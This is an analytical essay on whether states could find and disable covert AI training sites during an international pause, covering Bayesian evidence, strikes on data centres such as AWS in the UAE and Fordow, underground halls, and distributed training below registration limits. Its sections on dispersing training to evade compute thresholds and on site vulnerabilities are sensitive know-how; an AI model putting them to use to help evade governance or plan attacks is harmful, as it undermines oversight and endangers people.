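Suppose analysts have 1,000 industrial sites in a holdout state that are large enough to hide a cluster, and believe that exactly one of them does. Before looking more closely, they give each site a probability of 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999. They then learn four things about one of them. All the numbers here are invented:

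| Clue | Chance of seeing it at a covert site | Chance at an innocent site | Probability that the site is covert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady power use that the factory's output does not explain | 80% | 4% | 2% |
| More warm water than the factory should produce | 60% | 6% | 17% |
| A delivery of equipment normally used in data centres | 30% | 1% | 86% |
| An employee reports seeing AI servers | 10% | 0.2% | 99.7% |

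The first clue is 20 times as likely at a covert site as at any other, so the odds become 20 to 999, or about 2%. The later clues multiply the odds by 10, 30 and 50, which leaves the analysts close to certain even though none of the four clues would be convincing on its own.

Combining clues in this way works only if they are independent. Suppose half of the innocent factories with unexplained power use also release extra warm water, because whatever uses the power has to be cooled. Extra warm water is then only 1.2 times as likely at a covert site as at such a factory, instead of 10 times. The probability that the site is covert falls from 86% to 42% with the first three clues. With all four it is 97.3%, so the analysts' chance of being wrong rises from 0.3% to 2.7%. If they then discovered that the employee's report and the delivery record came from the same exile group, the report would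 add little and the probability would fall back to near 42%. American analysts made this sort of mistake about Iraq, where reports that seemed to support one another rested on less independent evidence than the analysts believed.

How sure a government should be before it attacks depends on the cost of each mistake. If it compares only attacking now with doing nothing, it should attack when:

probability that the site is covert > harm of a wrongful attack ÷ (harm of a wrongful attack + harm of sparing a real site)

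If attacking an innocent site and sparing a real one are equally bad, the threshold for attacking is 50%. If a wrongful attack is ten times worse, because it might start a war, the threshold is 91%. If sparing a real site is ten times worse, the threshold falls to 9%, and a government that followed the rule could hit ten innocent sites for every real one. Someone who believes that superintelligence would kill everyone could justify an even lower threshold. The formula leaves out the option of waiting for better evidence, which is nearly always worth taking while a site is under construction but much less attractive once training has begun.

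Intelligence agencies could also identify a building without being sure of its purpose. In 2007 the American and Israeli governments had the same photographs of Al Kibar. American intelligence agencies had high confidence that it was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, because they had not found a plant for extracting plutonium. President George W. Bush declined to bomb it for that reason, and Israel bombed it instead. Similarly, an agency might know that a hall contains 100,000 chips without knowing what they are computing. A state that had never signed an agreement could say that it was running a cloud service, and that claim might be true.

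## Whether bombs could disable a site once it was found

A government could disable a training site by destroying its chips or by cutting off their electricity or cooling. Either would interrupt a training run, but if the chips survive, the owner can repair the supply, load the last saved copy of the model and resume training. An attacker could probably use either method against an ordinary site above ground. If the site is deep underground, the attacker may be able to cut off the electricity or cooling even if it can't destroy the chips.

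### Data centres above ground

The best evidence about ordinary buildings comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. On 1 March, a fire broke out at Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). According to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, AWS at first said only that "objects" had started the fire and that the authorities had cut the power. Late the next day, it confirmed that the objects were drones. Drones hit two sites in the UAE directly, and another landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it (Fortune, 2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the attack, so the damage was probably deliberate.

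Other accounts differ in the details. 404 Media's headline, *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, refers to missiles instead of drones, and Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* puts the UAE sites in Abu Dhabi. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) counts strikes on three data centres without separating the near miss from the direct hits. Amazon's count of two direct hits and one near miss is the most reliable because Amazon owns the buildings.

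The drones damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and water from firefighting ruined more equipment. AWS divides each of its regions into "availability zones", groups of data centres with separate power supplies, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*, a copy of AWS's status messages, lists two of the three UAE zones as significantly impaired. Christian writes that the usual backup arrangements failed because several sites were damaged at once.

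Recovery was slow. By 3 March customers could use AWS's control panel again, but Red Hat's *AWS Outage* (2026) still listed most of the services behind it as offline. At the end of April AWS expected recovery to take several months, according to MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations*. On 15 September it gave up on one of the UAE zones. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that AWS could not restore anything customers had kept only there. AWS was still working on the other two zones and gave no date for finishing. Most customers had moved to other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

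The Bahrain region was also effectively offline in September, but the March drones may not be the main reason. In July Iran said it had destroyed Amazon's main site there with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

The UAE zone is therefore the clearer case. A few drones put it out of action for more than six months, about twice as long as a 100-day training run. The UAE's strong air defences shot down more than 2,000 Iranian drones in the first ten weeks of the war, but a data centre is a large target that cannot move, and a few drones got through.

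A holdout state might recover faster than Amazon did. Amazon could serve its customers from other countries and had little reason to hurry repair crews into a war zone. A government interrupted during a secret training run would move any servers that still worked to another building. Amazon has also not said how many servers it lost, so the case is better evidence that drones can stop a data centre for a long time than that they can destroy most of its chips. A state that wanted to destroy the chips could use much heavier weapons, and the light roof of an ordinary data hall would offer little protection.

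A year before these strikes, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) claimed that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for at least six months. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government, and had toured a large AI data centre with former special forces soldiers in November 2024.

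The claim rests on two people's estimates. A former soldier estimated the cost, and the site's head of security, when asked how long repairs would take, answered, "A year? Six months at least." Harris and Harris removed the details from the public version, so outsiders cannot check either figure. The cost estimate also holds only if the attacker already has the parts and can get them to the site, which would be the main difficulty in a hostile country. Perrigo adds in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that Harris and Harris had heard of a real attempt to attack a key component at a similar, unnamed site, which would have closed the site for months if it had worked.

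Harris and Harris also call the weakness easy to fix, since simple additions to the building would block the cheapest versions of the attack. A state that expected an attack would presumably make these additions. The long repair time is a more persuasive reason to think bombs could disable a site, because it depends mainly on the supply of parts. Some critical components have waiting lists of several years, and many come mostly from China. A small holdout under sanctions might wait longer for replacements than an American company would. But China could give the damaged site priority for parts made in its own factories, so an estimate based on an American data centre probably overstates how long a Chinese one would be closed.

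### How rock protects a buried hall

A penetrating bomb has a long, narrow steel case and is much heavier than an ordinary bomb. Its weight and speed drive it into the earth, and a fuse delays the explosion until the bomb is underground. It goes much deeper in soft soil than in hard rock or strong concrete. Designers cannot get much more depth by adding speed, because the case breaks up if it hits too fast.

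Bigger bombs can penetrate deeper, but they quickly become impractical. At a given speed, depth increases roughly in proportion to the weight behind each square centimetre of the nose. To go twice as deep, a bomb of the same shape would have to be twice as long and twice as wide, and so eight times as heavy. The largest American penetrating bomb, the GBU-57, weighs about 13.6 tonnes. A version that reached twice as deep would weigh about 109 tonnes, four times as much as the two GBU-57s a B-2 bomber can carry. The owner of a buried site can double its protection by extending a tunnel further into the mountain.

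A bomb can damage the hall without reaching it, because the explosion sends a shock through the rock. The shock weakens with distance, and here too, doing the same damage from twice as far away takes about eight times as much explosive. Several bombs can also hit the same spot in turn, each starting from the hole the last one left. So there is no exact depth at which a site becomes safe.

### What the bombing of Fordow achieved

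In June 2025 Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites, including the underground enrichment halls at Natanz and Fordow. The Natanz halls were fairly shallow, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli Strikes* quotes the IAEA's view that Israel's penetrating bombs had seriously damaged them. Fordow, which Western intelligence had exposed in 2009, was inside a mountain. According to CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*, Israel controlled the air but had no bomb that could penetrate deep enough to reach it.

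On 22 June the United States used the GBU-57 in combat for the first time, dropping 12 on Fordow and two on Natanz. Press reports usually give the bomb's penetration depth as about 60 metres, often without specifying the type of ground, and the depth of Fordow's halls as 80 to 90 metres. If both figures are right, a single bomb would not have reached the halls, so the attackers were relying on repeated hits and shock waves.

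Nobody outside Iran could see the result. Satellite images showed craters, holes in the ridge and what might be collapsed tunnel entrances but, as Fortune (2025) reported, no sign of damage to the halls. The next day Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said nobody could yet assess the damage underground. The Irish Times (2025) quotes him as expecting it to be "very significant", because the bombs carried so much explosive and centrifuges are extremely sensitive to vibration. He later said Fordow's centrifuges were no longer working.

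President Trump said the strikes had obliterated Iran's nuclear programme. *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* (Davenport, 2025) reports that early intelligence assessments put the setback at only months. Ynetnews' *IAEA chief* adds that a leaked American assessment found most of the enriched uranium intact. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because they are partly about different things. The bombs could have wrecked every centrifuge at Fordow while leaving Iran with its uranium, its engineers and perhaps machines elsewhere. Likewise, whether bombs can wreck one AI site is a separate question from how fast a national AI programme could recover.

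Later evidence suggests that the attack on Fordow itself worked. In September 2025 Iran International reported the IAEA's judgement, based on satellite images, that the plant had suffered very significant damage. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes the bombed enrichment plants as "destroyed or badly damaged". But inspectors have still not been inside. Seventeen months after the bombing, Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported that Iran was refusing them access to every site that had been attacked. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* notes that nuclear sites came under attack again in the war that began in February 2026, which will make it harder to tell what the first bombs did.

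The attackers also missed things they had not located. On 12 June 2025, the day before the bombing began, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant at Isfahan. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network there that the attackers targeted. But in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was, or whether it contained nuclear material.

Bombing would probably do less damage to chips than to the centrifuges at Fordow. A centrifuge is a thin tube whose rim moves faster than sound, and a slight jolt can wreck it. Chips have no moving parts, and owners routinely ship servers by lorry and aircraft. Falling rock, burst pipes and dust would still ruin many servers, but a shock that destroyed a whole hall of centrifuges might leave most chips usable. Grossi's forecast depended partly on the fragility of centrifuges, so it does not apply to a data centre in the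 same mountain.

An AI site is easier to stop than an enrichment plant in another respect. It uses far more electricity and gives off far more heat, so it depends more on power coming in and heat going out through the rock. The heat would also help the attacker judge whether a strike had worked. If warm water stopped flowing from the site after the strike and did not return, the chips were very likely off. An enrichment plant releases too little heat to provide such clear evidence.

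The B-2s also had to fly almost directly over Fordow, after Israel had spent more than a week destroying Iran's air defences. A drone or cruise missile can reach a surface site from hundreds of kilometres away, but a bomb that weighs as much as a loaded lorry needs a large aircraft to carry it to the target. The same operation over central China would be far more dangerous, and few states other than the United States could attempt it anywhere.

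### Data centres that are already underground

Companies have run data centres in caves, mines and old bunkers for years. Miller (2026), in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*, describes one called Pionen in a wartime civil defence shelter about 30 metres below Stockholm. In the United States, Iron Mountain's data centre in a former limestone mine in Pennsylvania is 67 metres underground and Bluebird's in Missouri is 26 metres underground, according to Silverlinings. Most such sites are in spaces already dug for another purpose, and Miller calls the approach expensive.

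The most relevant example is Lefdal, a data centre in a former mine on the west coast of Norway. According to DCD's *Data mining* (2025), it was using 80 MW, with another 120 MW in its second phase, and its owners hope to add 200 MW more on a lower level. 80 MW could power the servers for about 60,000 H100s. Cold water from a 500-metre-deep fjord cools the site, and little except a rock face is visible from outside.

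DCD puts Lefdal 60 metres below sea level and 700 metres inside the mountain, whereas ABB, which supplied equipment, gave 150 metres when the site opened. Protection from bombs depends on the thickness of rock overhead, which varies with the shape of the mountain, and none of these figures measures it. Pionen, Bluebird and perhaps Iron Mountain are shallow enough that a GBU-57 might reach them. Their owners were mostly guarding against storms, burglars and power cuts, and a state preparing for an air attack would choose a deeper site.

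Whether a state could bury a training site depends heavily on its size:

| Power | Existing example | Cooling water needed, if it warms by 5 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | One standard hall at Lefdal | 0.5 cubic metres a second |
| 100 MW | Slightly more than Lefdal was using in 2025 | 5 cubic metres a second |
| 1,000 MW | None | 48 cubic metres a second |

Any state with an unused mine near a river could easily bury a 10 MW facility. Burying a 100 MW facility is practical in the right place, as Lefdal shows, but few places have a ready-made cavern beside both cold water and a strong electricity supply.

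A 1,000 MW site would fill 70 to 100 of Lefdal's halls and need about as much cooling water as a large nuclear power station. Digging new caverns for it would produce 330 lorry loads of rock a day for a year, ten times as much as for 100,000 H100s. A rich state could do this, since engineers have put large hydroelectric stations inside mountains, but the work would take years and be hard to pass off as a road tunnel. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors claim that frontier data centres are too large and too hot to bury easily. Their claim is right about the largest sites but much weaker for a site with 100,000 H100s.

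The extra cost of building underground would not deter a government. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) quotes Larry Hall, who owns an American bunker company, as saying that a bunker data centre costs over $2,000 a square foot, twice as much as one above ground. A site for 100,000 H100s might need 20,000 square metres by Koopmanschap and Barten's compact estimate, or 90,000 by Lefdal's more generous layout. At Hall's price, burial would add between $200 million and $1 billion. By Epoch AI's figures, the whole site would cost about $5.7 billion above ground, most of it for servers, so burial would raise the total by between 4% and 17%.

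Construction time is a bigger problem for the builder. Hall thinks an underground data centre takes more than three years to build, against one and a half to three on the surface. Other states would have longer to notice the work, and could attack before the chips arrived, while the tunnels were still empty and open. Using an existing mine largely removes the attackers' advantage. Customers at the Lefdal mine usually wait only about 12 months from signing a contract to starting up.

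The strikes on Amazon may also encourage more underground building, which Tom's Hardware reports the UAE is now considering. Each successful attack on a surface site gives other owners, including innocent ones, a reason to build underground. As more of them do, an underground data center becomes weaker evidence that a state has something to hide.

### Cutting off a buried site

Even a site that no bomb can reach needs electricity and a way to get rid of its heat, so an attacker who could not destroy the chips might still keep them switched off. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) makes the general point that reinforced or underground halls are expensive and may not help much against repeated drone attacks or damage to the outside power supply.

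A large site that lost its cooling would have to shut down its servers within minutes at most. If 150 MW of heat went into the air of halls with a volume of 120,000 cubic metres, the air would warm by about 1 °C every second. Water in the pipes would absorb some of the heat and slow the warming slightly. The servers would shut down automatically, which would protect the chips, but the owner could not use them until somebody repaired the cooling.

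Losing outside electricity might not stop the site so suddenly, because it could have generators. At this scale, though, diesel generators would need constant fuel deliveries by lorry, and inside a mountain they would also need fresh air and an exhaust. They could more easily power the site during a short repair than for a 100-day run. A site with its own reactor or hydroelectric turbines would be much harder to cut off, which is another advantage of the dam in *AI 2040*.

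Cutting a site's data links would disrupt it least, because it could keep training on the data it already had. Staff could bring in more data on disks and carry the finished model out the same way.

The main objection to relying on these connections is that the owner can duplicate them. Lefdal has two grid supplies, each expandable to 200 MW, and 12 separate heat exchangers on one level alone. Datacenter Forum's *Lefdal Mine Data Centers* (2023) reports that the company put its new transformers in their own halls deep inside the mountain. The company did all this for ordinary commercial reasons. A state that expected an attack could go further and keep spare pumps and transformers underground, which would avoid the waiting lists that Harris and Harris describe.

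Extra power lines and water pipes would make a secret site harder to disable but easier for satellites to spot. A site with six connections would look less like the factory or military base it was supposed to be than a site with one. An owner who cares most about secrecy will probably accept the weakness of having few connections, at least until someone discovers the site.

Iran's repairs since 2025 give a rough idea of how quickly a state can reopen a bombed tunnel. Satellite images from 8 and 13 July, about two and a half weeks after the attack on Fordow, showed new access roads and soil over the craters, according to MCAC's *Iran Update*. An expert it cites thought that workers had reached one of the tunnel entrances by 1 July. At Isfahan, American strikes destroyed tunnel entrances and ventilation. Iran International reports that by September Iran had restored limited access through at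 least one entrance, although the enrichment plant thought to be inside did not look ready to operate. Clearing a road is much easier than restoring 180 MW of power and cooling, so these cases probably understate how long a data centre would stay offline.

If the owner can repair the connections, the attacker has to keep coming back. Suppose a site needs a certain number of days of computing, each attack stops it for the same length of time, and the attacks come at regular intervals. The run then takes:

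total time = days of computing needed × interval between attacks ÷ (interval − length of each stoppage)

Suppose, using invented figures, that each attack stops the site for 30 days. If the attacker strikes every 60 days, the chips run half the time, and a training run that needs 100 days takes about 200. If the attacker strikes every 40 days, the run takes about 400 days, and if every 30, it never finishes. The owner can shorten the delay by repairing faster, and the attacker can lengthen it by striking as soon as the site gives off heat again.

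A coalition that controlled the sky over a small holdout could probably keep attacking the site for some time. Each round would need only weapons that could damage equipment on the surface, and Amazon's experience suggests that those need not be large. But the holdout could use the pauses between attacks to move chips to other sites. A great power could also shoot down many of the attackers, repair the damage with parts from its own factories, and strike back at the attacker's data centres. The first attack on a great power might do real damage, but the attacker couldn't count on being able to make a fifth or a tenth.

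Destroying chips in a hall too deep for bombs would mean sending people in. In September 2024 Israeli commandos landed near Masyaf in Syria, entered an underground missile factory, planted explosives and flew out within a few hours. Syria's defences were weak, the target was close to Israel, and the Israelis had watched the site for years. A similar raid on a guarded mountain facility deep inside a nuclear-armed state would be close to impossible.

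## Whether distributed training leaves nothing to strike

The attacks described so far depend on the chips being in one place. If a state divided a training run among many sites, an attacker would have to find and disable most of them, and each site would be smaller and harder to detect. For a long time, the volume of data that chips exchange during training made distributed training impractical. Researchers have since cut that volume several hundredfold, with some loss of efficiency.

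### Why training normally needs fast links

The simplest way to distribute a training run is to give each group of chips a full copy of the model and different examples to work through. At the end of each step, each group has a gradient, a list of corrections with one number for every parameter. The groups average their gradients before starting the next step, so that every copy changes in the same way. Chips in a conventional run update one another several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

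For a model with 100 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one gradient is 200 GB. Sending it would take about 27 minutes over a 1 Gbit/s connection, or four seconds over a single 400 Gbit/s link of the kind found in modern data centres. A large training run also has many steps. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the number for DeepSeek-V3 at about 235,000. At 27 minutes per step, the exchanges alone would take nearly 12 years.

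### How sites can train mostly on their own

Most of the newer methods descend from DiLoCo, which Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, developed at Google DeepMind. It works like this:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a fixed number of steps, which can be as many as 500.
3. Each site works out how far its parameters have moved since the last exchange.
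4. The sites average these changes and apply the result to the shared model, carrying over some of the direction of earlier updates.
5. Every site replaces its copy with the new shared model and starts again.

With 500 steps between exchanges, a run of 235,000 steps needs only 470 exchanges. In the example above, communication time falls from 12 years to about nine days. Douillard and colleagues found that training this way across eight groups of chips worked as well as ordinary training.

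Later methods also shrink each message. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used a method in which each site sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, rounded to two bits each. The site records what it left out and adds it to the next message, so the information arrives late instead of being lost. This shrinks a 200 GB message to less than 3 GB, which takes 22 seconds to send at 1 Gbit/s. Another refinement sends the model in pieces while the chips keep computing, so they are rarely idle.

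The main drawback is that the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and averaging them wastes some of the work. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) measured this loss for small numbers of sites. From those results, Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. If the same trend holds up to 10,000 sites, a run would need about six times as much compute as at one site.

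Each site must also have enough memory for the whole model. Developers can avoid this by splitting the model's layers among the sites, but the sites then have to pass data to one another at every step.

Some later stages of training are easier to disperse. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer trains the model on the results. Generating the attempts takes much of the computing, and scattered machines can do it with slightly outdated copies of the model. The company Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 nodes, or separate groups of chips, this way for its INTELLECT-2 model.

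### The largest runs so far

Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues described in March 2026, is the largest completed run of this kind with published results. The model has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the limit in MIRI's draft agreement. Around 20 participants worked on it at any time, most with eight Nvidia B200 chips. They computed for 20 minutes, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates over ordinary internet connections.

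The model scored 67% on a standard test of general knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a data centre in 2023 on nearly twice as much text, scored 66%. The two models had different training data, so the scores don't isolate the effect of distributing the training, but they make a severe loss of quality unlikely. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thought people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024, but called it "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

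A larger model, Orion-100B, was trained only to test the system. Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes splitting the model's 100 billion parameters among 48 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in five American data centres. The chips trained the model at about 65% of the speed of chips in one building. The developers stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of what Covenant-72B received, so the run is little evidence of how good a finished model would be. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a 12-billion-parameter model trained across four American regions matched the quality of one trained in a single data centre.

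All of these runs used far less compute than frontier runs. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. But the compute used in dispersed runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the largest conventional runs. If both trends continued, dispersed runs would match the largest conventional ones in about five and a half years.

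Epoch AI doesn't expect that to happen this decade, mainly because it doubts that these networks can gather enough chips. It thinks slow connections probably won't prevent much larger runs. It compares the networks with two precedents. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, had enough computing power at its peak for a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the size of GPT-4's. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, which would buy enough AI hardware for 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. On this basis, the largest networks could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold.

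This forecast covers volunteers and small companies, and is less reassuring about a state. A government that had kept several hundred thousand chips off the register would already have the computing power these networks lack. Its remaining task would be the engineering, which Epoch AI considers feasible.

### A few large campuses

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link several of their own data centres from communities that pool small machines over the internet. The difference matters to an attacker because a company's linked data centres are still large enough to find.

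Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches an extreme version of distributed training, a 10 GW run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would draw at least 300 MW. A 4,800 km ring of private optical fibre would connect them, with each link carrying 30 times as much data as a large transatlantic cable. The sites could then exchange full gradients at every step, so the design doesn't need DiLoCo. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days.

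A state that copied this design would give its enemies 23 targets, each bigger than the 180 to 210 MW site discussed earlier and just as visible. The design would do little to hide the training, but it would make an attack a bigger operation. How much bigger depends on whether the remaining sites can keep training without the ones that are hit.

In an ordinary distributed training run, every site waits for all the others at each step, so losing one stops the run until engineers redistribute its work. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, describes a method that removes this weakness. Each site trains at its own pace, and a central program merges whatever updates have arrived. If a site stops responding, the others continue without it, and it can catch up when it returns. New sites can join partway through, and sites can use different kinds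 of chip, which would suit a state with a mixed collection of smuggled hardware.

The Google team tested this by simulating the failures that 1.2 million chips would suffer if each broke down about once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds. With the work divided among eight groups, the chips spent 88% of their time on useful training, compared with 58% in a conventional system that could also drop failed chips. The resulting models were about equally good. But the largest models in the team's experiments had only 9 billion parameters, and broken chips came back after a delay, whereas a bombed site might never come back.

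If sites are equal in size and the survivors can continue, the length of a run after an attack is roughly:

total time = days before the attack + days of work left × original sites ÷ surviving sites

If a 100-day training run is spread across 20 sites and attacked on day 50, destroying five sites extends the run to 117 days, and destroying ten extends it to 150. The attacker has to destroy 17 of the 20 to extend it past a year. Each site also holds a full copy of the model, so the surviving sites lose almost none of the work already done.

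Distributed training adds a weakness that a single isolated site doesn't have, because sites that share a run depend on the data links between them. An attacker could cut a long private cable far more easily than it could destroy a data centre. A well-prepared state could splice the cable or switch to DiLoCo over ordinary connections, so the cut would probably slow its training for only days or weeks.

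### Sites just too small to see

A holdout state could also choose an intermediate layout, such as 100 sites with 1,000 H100s each. The servers at each site would draw about 1.3 MW, which is below the size at which satellite searches have worked. Extending Epoch AI's rule for lost efficiency to 100 sites gives a penalty of about 2.5. The 100,000 chips would then do the work of about 40,000, and a run that would otherwise take 100 days would take about eight months. The penalty is a guess because the published experiments stop at far fewer sites.

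This may be the most worrying arrangement for a coalition that relies on force. The state would give up more than half of its computing power, but it would still have far more than the volunteer networks have. It would need only enough staff for 100 ordinary-looking buildings. An attacker that found and destroyed 30 of them would have achieved very little.

Such sites would still be far above the registration limit in MIRI's draft. That wouldn't matter to a state that had never signed, but a cheating member has a reason to use smaller sites, because inspectors who found an unregistered cluster of 1,000 chips would have clear evidence of a violation.

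### Thousands of nodes below the registration limit

In April 2026, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* described a loophole in the draft. A node with no more than 16 H100-equivalents was legal on its own, so if inspectors found one, its owner could deny that it was part of anything larger. Splitting a run among such nodes was already forbidden, because the draft's definition of a cluster included chips "networked to perform workloads together". The definition also counted nodes as linked if they exchanged more than 25 Gbit/s, but newer training methods need far less. The drafters had expected slow connections to make distributed training impractical.

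The full study followed in May. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, built a simulator to estimate what an evader could achieve with nodes under the 16-chip limit, connections of 100 Mbit/s and about two years. It starts with the raw computing power of the nodes and subtracts what they lose by exchanging updates rarely, compressing them and drifting apart. Drift usually costs the most. It then makes a second deduction, because a small node can't hold a large model, and training a small model for too long is wasteful. The cheapest arrangements were:

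| Compute after losses from dispersal (FLOP) | Comparable figure | Nodes | Hardware cost | Compute for an equally good model in one data centre (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Limit in MIRI's draft | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | Threshold in the EU's AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 2.1 × 10²⁵ | GPT-4 | 101 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Llama 3.1 405B | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
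| 10²⁶ | Threshold in California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

An evader could therefore exceed the draft's limit with two nodes in two rooms, and even a single node of 16 H100s could reach it in two years. Exceeding the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in 2025, would take 34 nodes at most. These operations would be small and cheap, and hardly any of the usual ways of finding a data centre would apply to them.

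The bottom row is much less favourable to the evader. After two years and $3.8 billion, the evader would have a model about as good as one trained in a data centre with as much compute as GPT-4, a 2023 model. Rahman considers the last column too pessimistic where the excess training is modest, since developers often train small models for longer to make them cheaper to run. But in the bottom row, the model is trained on 51 times as much text as is ideal for its size.

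Dispersal also makes training much slower. The bottom row uses about 75,000 H100s. On the assumptions behind MIRI's thresholds, the same chips in one building would perform 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks. A state that dispersed its chips this thoroughly would avoid a short, visible run, but its enemies would have two years to discover the longer one.

Real evaders might do better or worse than the simulator predicts. Rahman based its main efficiency estimates on experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model, and extended them to as many as 250 times that number. The training run for Covenant-72B compressed its updates almost ten times as much as the simulator had first assumed, with negligible loss of quality, so Rahman raised the simulator's compression figure. The simulator also assumes an unlimited supply of good training data, which real evaders might not have. Rahman thinks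 the finding that small nodes can pass the thresholds is robust, but that the precise figures above 10²⁶ FLOP are very uncertain.

### What the memory limit changes

MIRI addressed this with the memory threshold, which covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Under the old wording, an evader could put 50 A100s in a node. A100s are slower than H100s, so 50 of them stay under the limit on computing power, but together they have 4,000 GB of memory and can hold a much larger model than 16 H100s can. The new limit cuts the largest model that fits in one node from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion.

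According to MIRI's April summary, this "nearly doubles the cost" of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces evaders to use five times as many nodes. The full paper keeps the five-fold increase in nodes but puts the extra cost at roughly 50% for a model of 10²⁵ FLOP. The later cost figure is probably better, since the paper includes more of the calculation behind it.

Neither figure applies to every evader. Rahman's cheapest arrangements for 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP already use nodes of 16 H100s, which have exactly 1,280 GB of memory, so they comply with the new rule. The same is true at 10²⁵ FLOP if the nodes have connections of at least 300 Mbit/s, which a government could easily arrange. The memory limit mostly affects evaders in the middle of the range who have slow connections. It is an easy improvement to the draft, but it doesn't close the loophole.

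### Finding the nodes, and then hitting them

MIRI relies more on the likelihood of a leak. The April summary argues that such a network would need tens of thousands of nodes, that technicians would have to visit each one, and that someone would reveal the secret. This is plausible for the largest networks. If each technician had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking per year, the invented rate used earlier, a network with 1,000 technicians would have an 86% chance of a leak within two years.

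But no arrangement in Rahman's results reaches "tens of thousands", and the smaller ones are much safer for the evader. Ten people could look after 34 nodes, and at the same rate the chance of a leak within two years would be 2%. Rahman is also more cautious than the April summary, rating the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes "high" against companies and other private groups but "low" against states, which can threaten or isolate the people involved.

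Internet traffic would reveal little. Each node needs less than 40 Mbit/s, below what an average American household connection can send, and its owner can encrypt and disguise the traffic. But dispersal wastes computing power, so an evader needs more chips for the same result. More chips then go missing from the register, which makes the evasion easier to detect. Rahman rates chip registers "medium" against states, higher than whistleblowers.

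Even a perfect list of addresses might not help an attacker much. Each node in the largest network would need only a room, which could be in an office, a school or a block of flats. Even if every weapon hit its target, striking 4,706 such rooms would take more than twice as many weapons as the number of drones the UAE shot down in the first ten weeks of the Iran war, which was about 2,000. Most of the weapons would land among people who had nothing to do with the project. Destroying half the nodes would only slow the training run, because the rest could carry on.

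Raids would be more practical than bombs where the authorities cooperate. If a company in a member state ran the network, police could seize the nodes. Rahman recommends inspecting them all at once so the operators can't adapt.

An attacker might have more success attacking the network that connects the nodes. In Rahman's simulations, the hardware needed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in two years costs $31 million at 100 Mbit/s, $119 million at 30 Mbit/s and $2.8 billion at 10 Mbit/s. An attacker that could hold a country's internet speeds below 10 Mbit/s would cripple the run without finding any of the chips. But it would have to keep speeds that low across the whole country for months, and the government could give its nodes priority on the remaining capacity. Widespread power cuts would also work, but like the loss of the internet, they would mainly harm the population.

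### Consumer hardware

The hardest case would be a training run on ordinary gaming computers. Records of data-centre chips wouldn't include them, and their graphics cards generally lack the high-bandwidth memory counted under MIRI's new limit. Millions of homes also have these computers, so finding one wouldn't show that it was being used for covert training. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that if developers can break training into pieces that fit such machines, networks of small actors could train capable models without large data centres.

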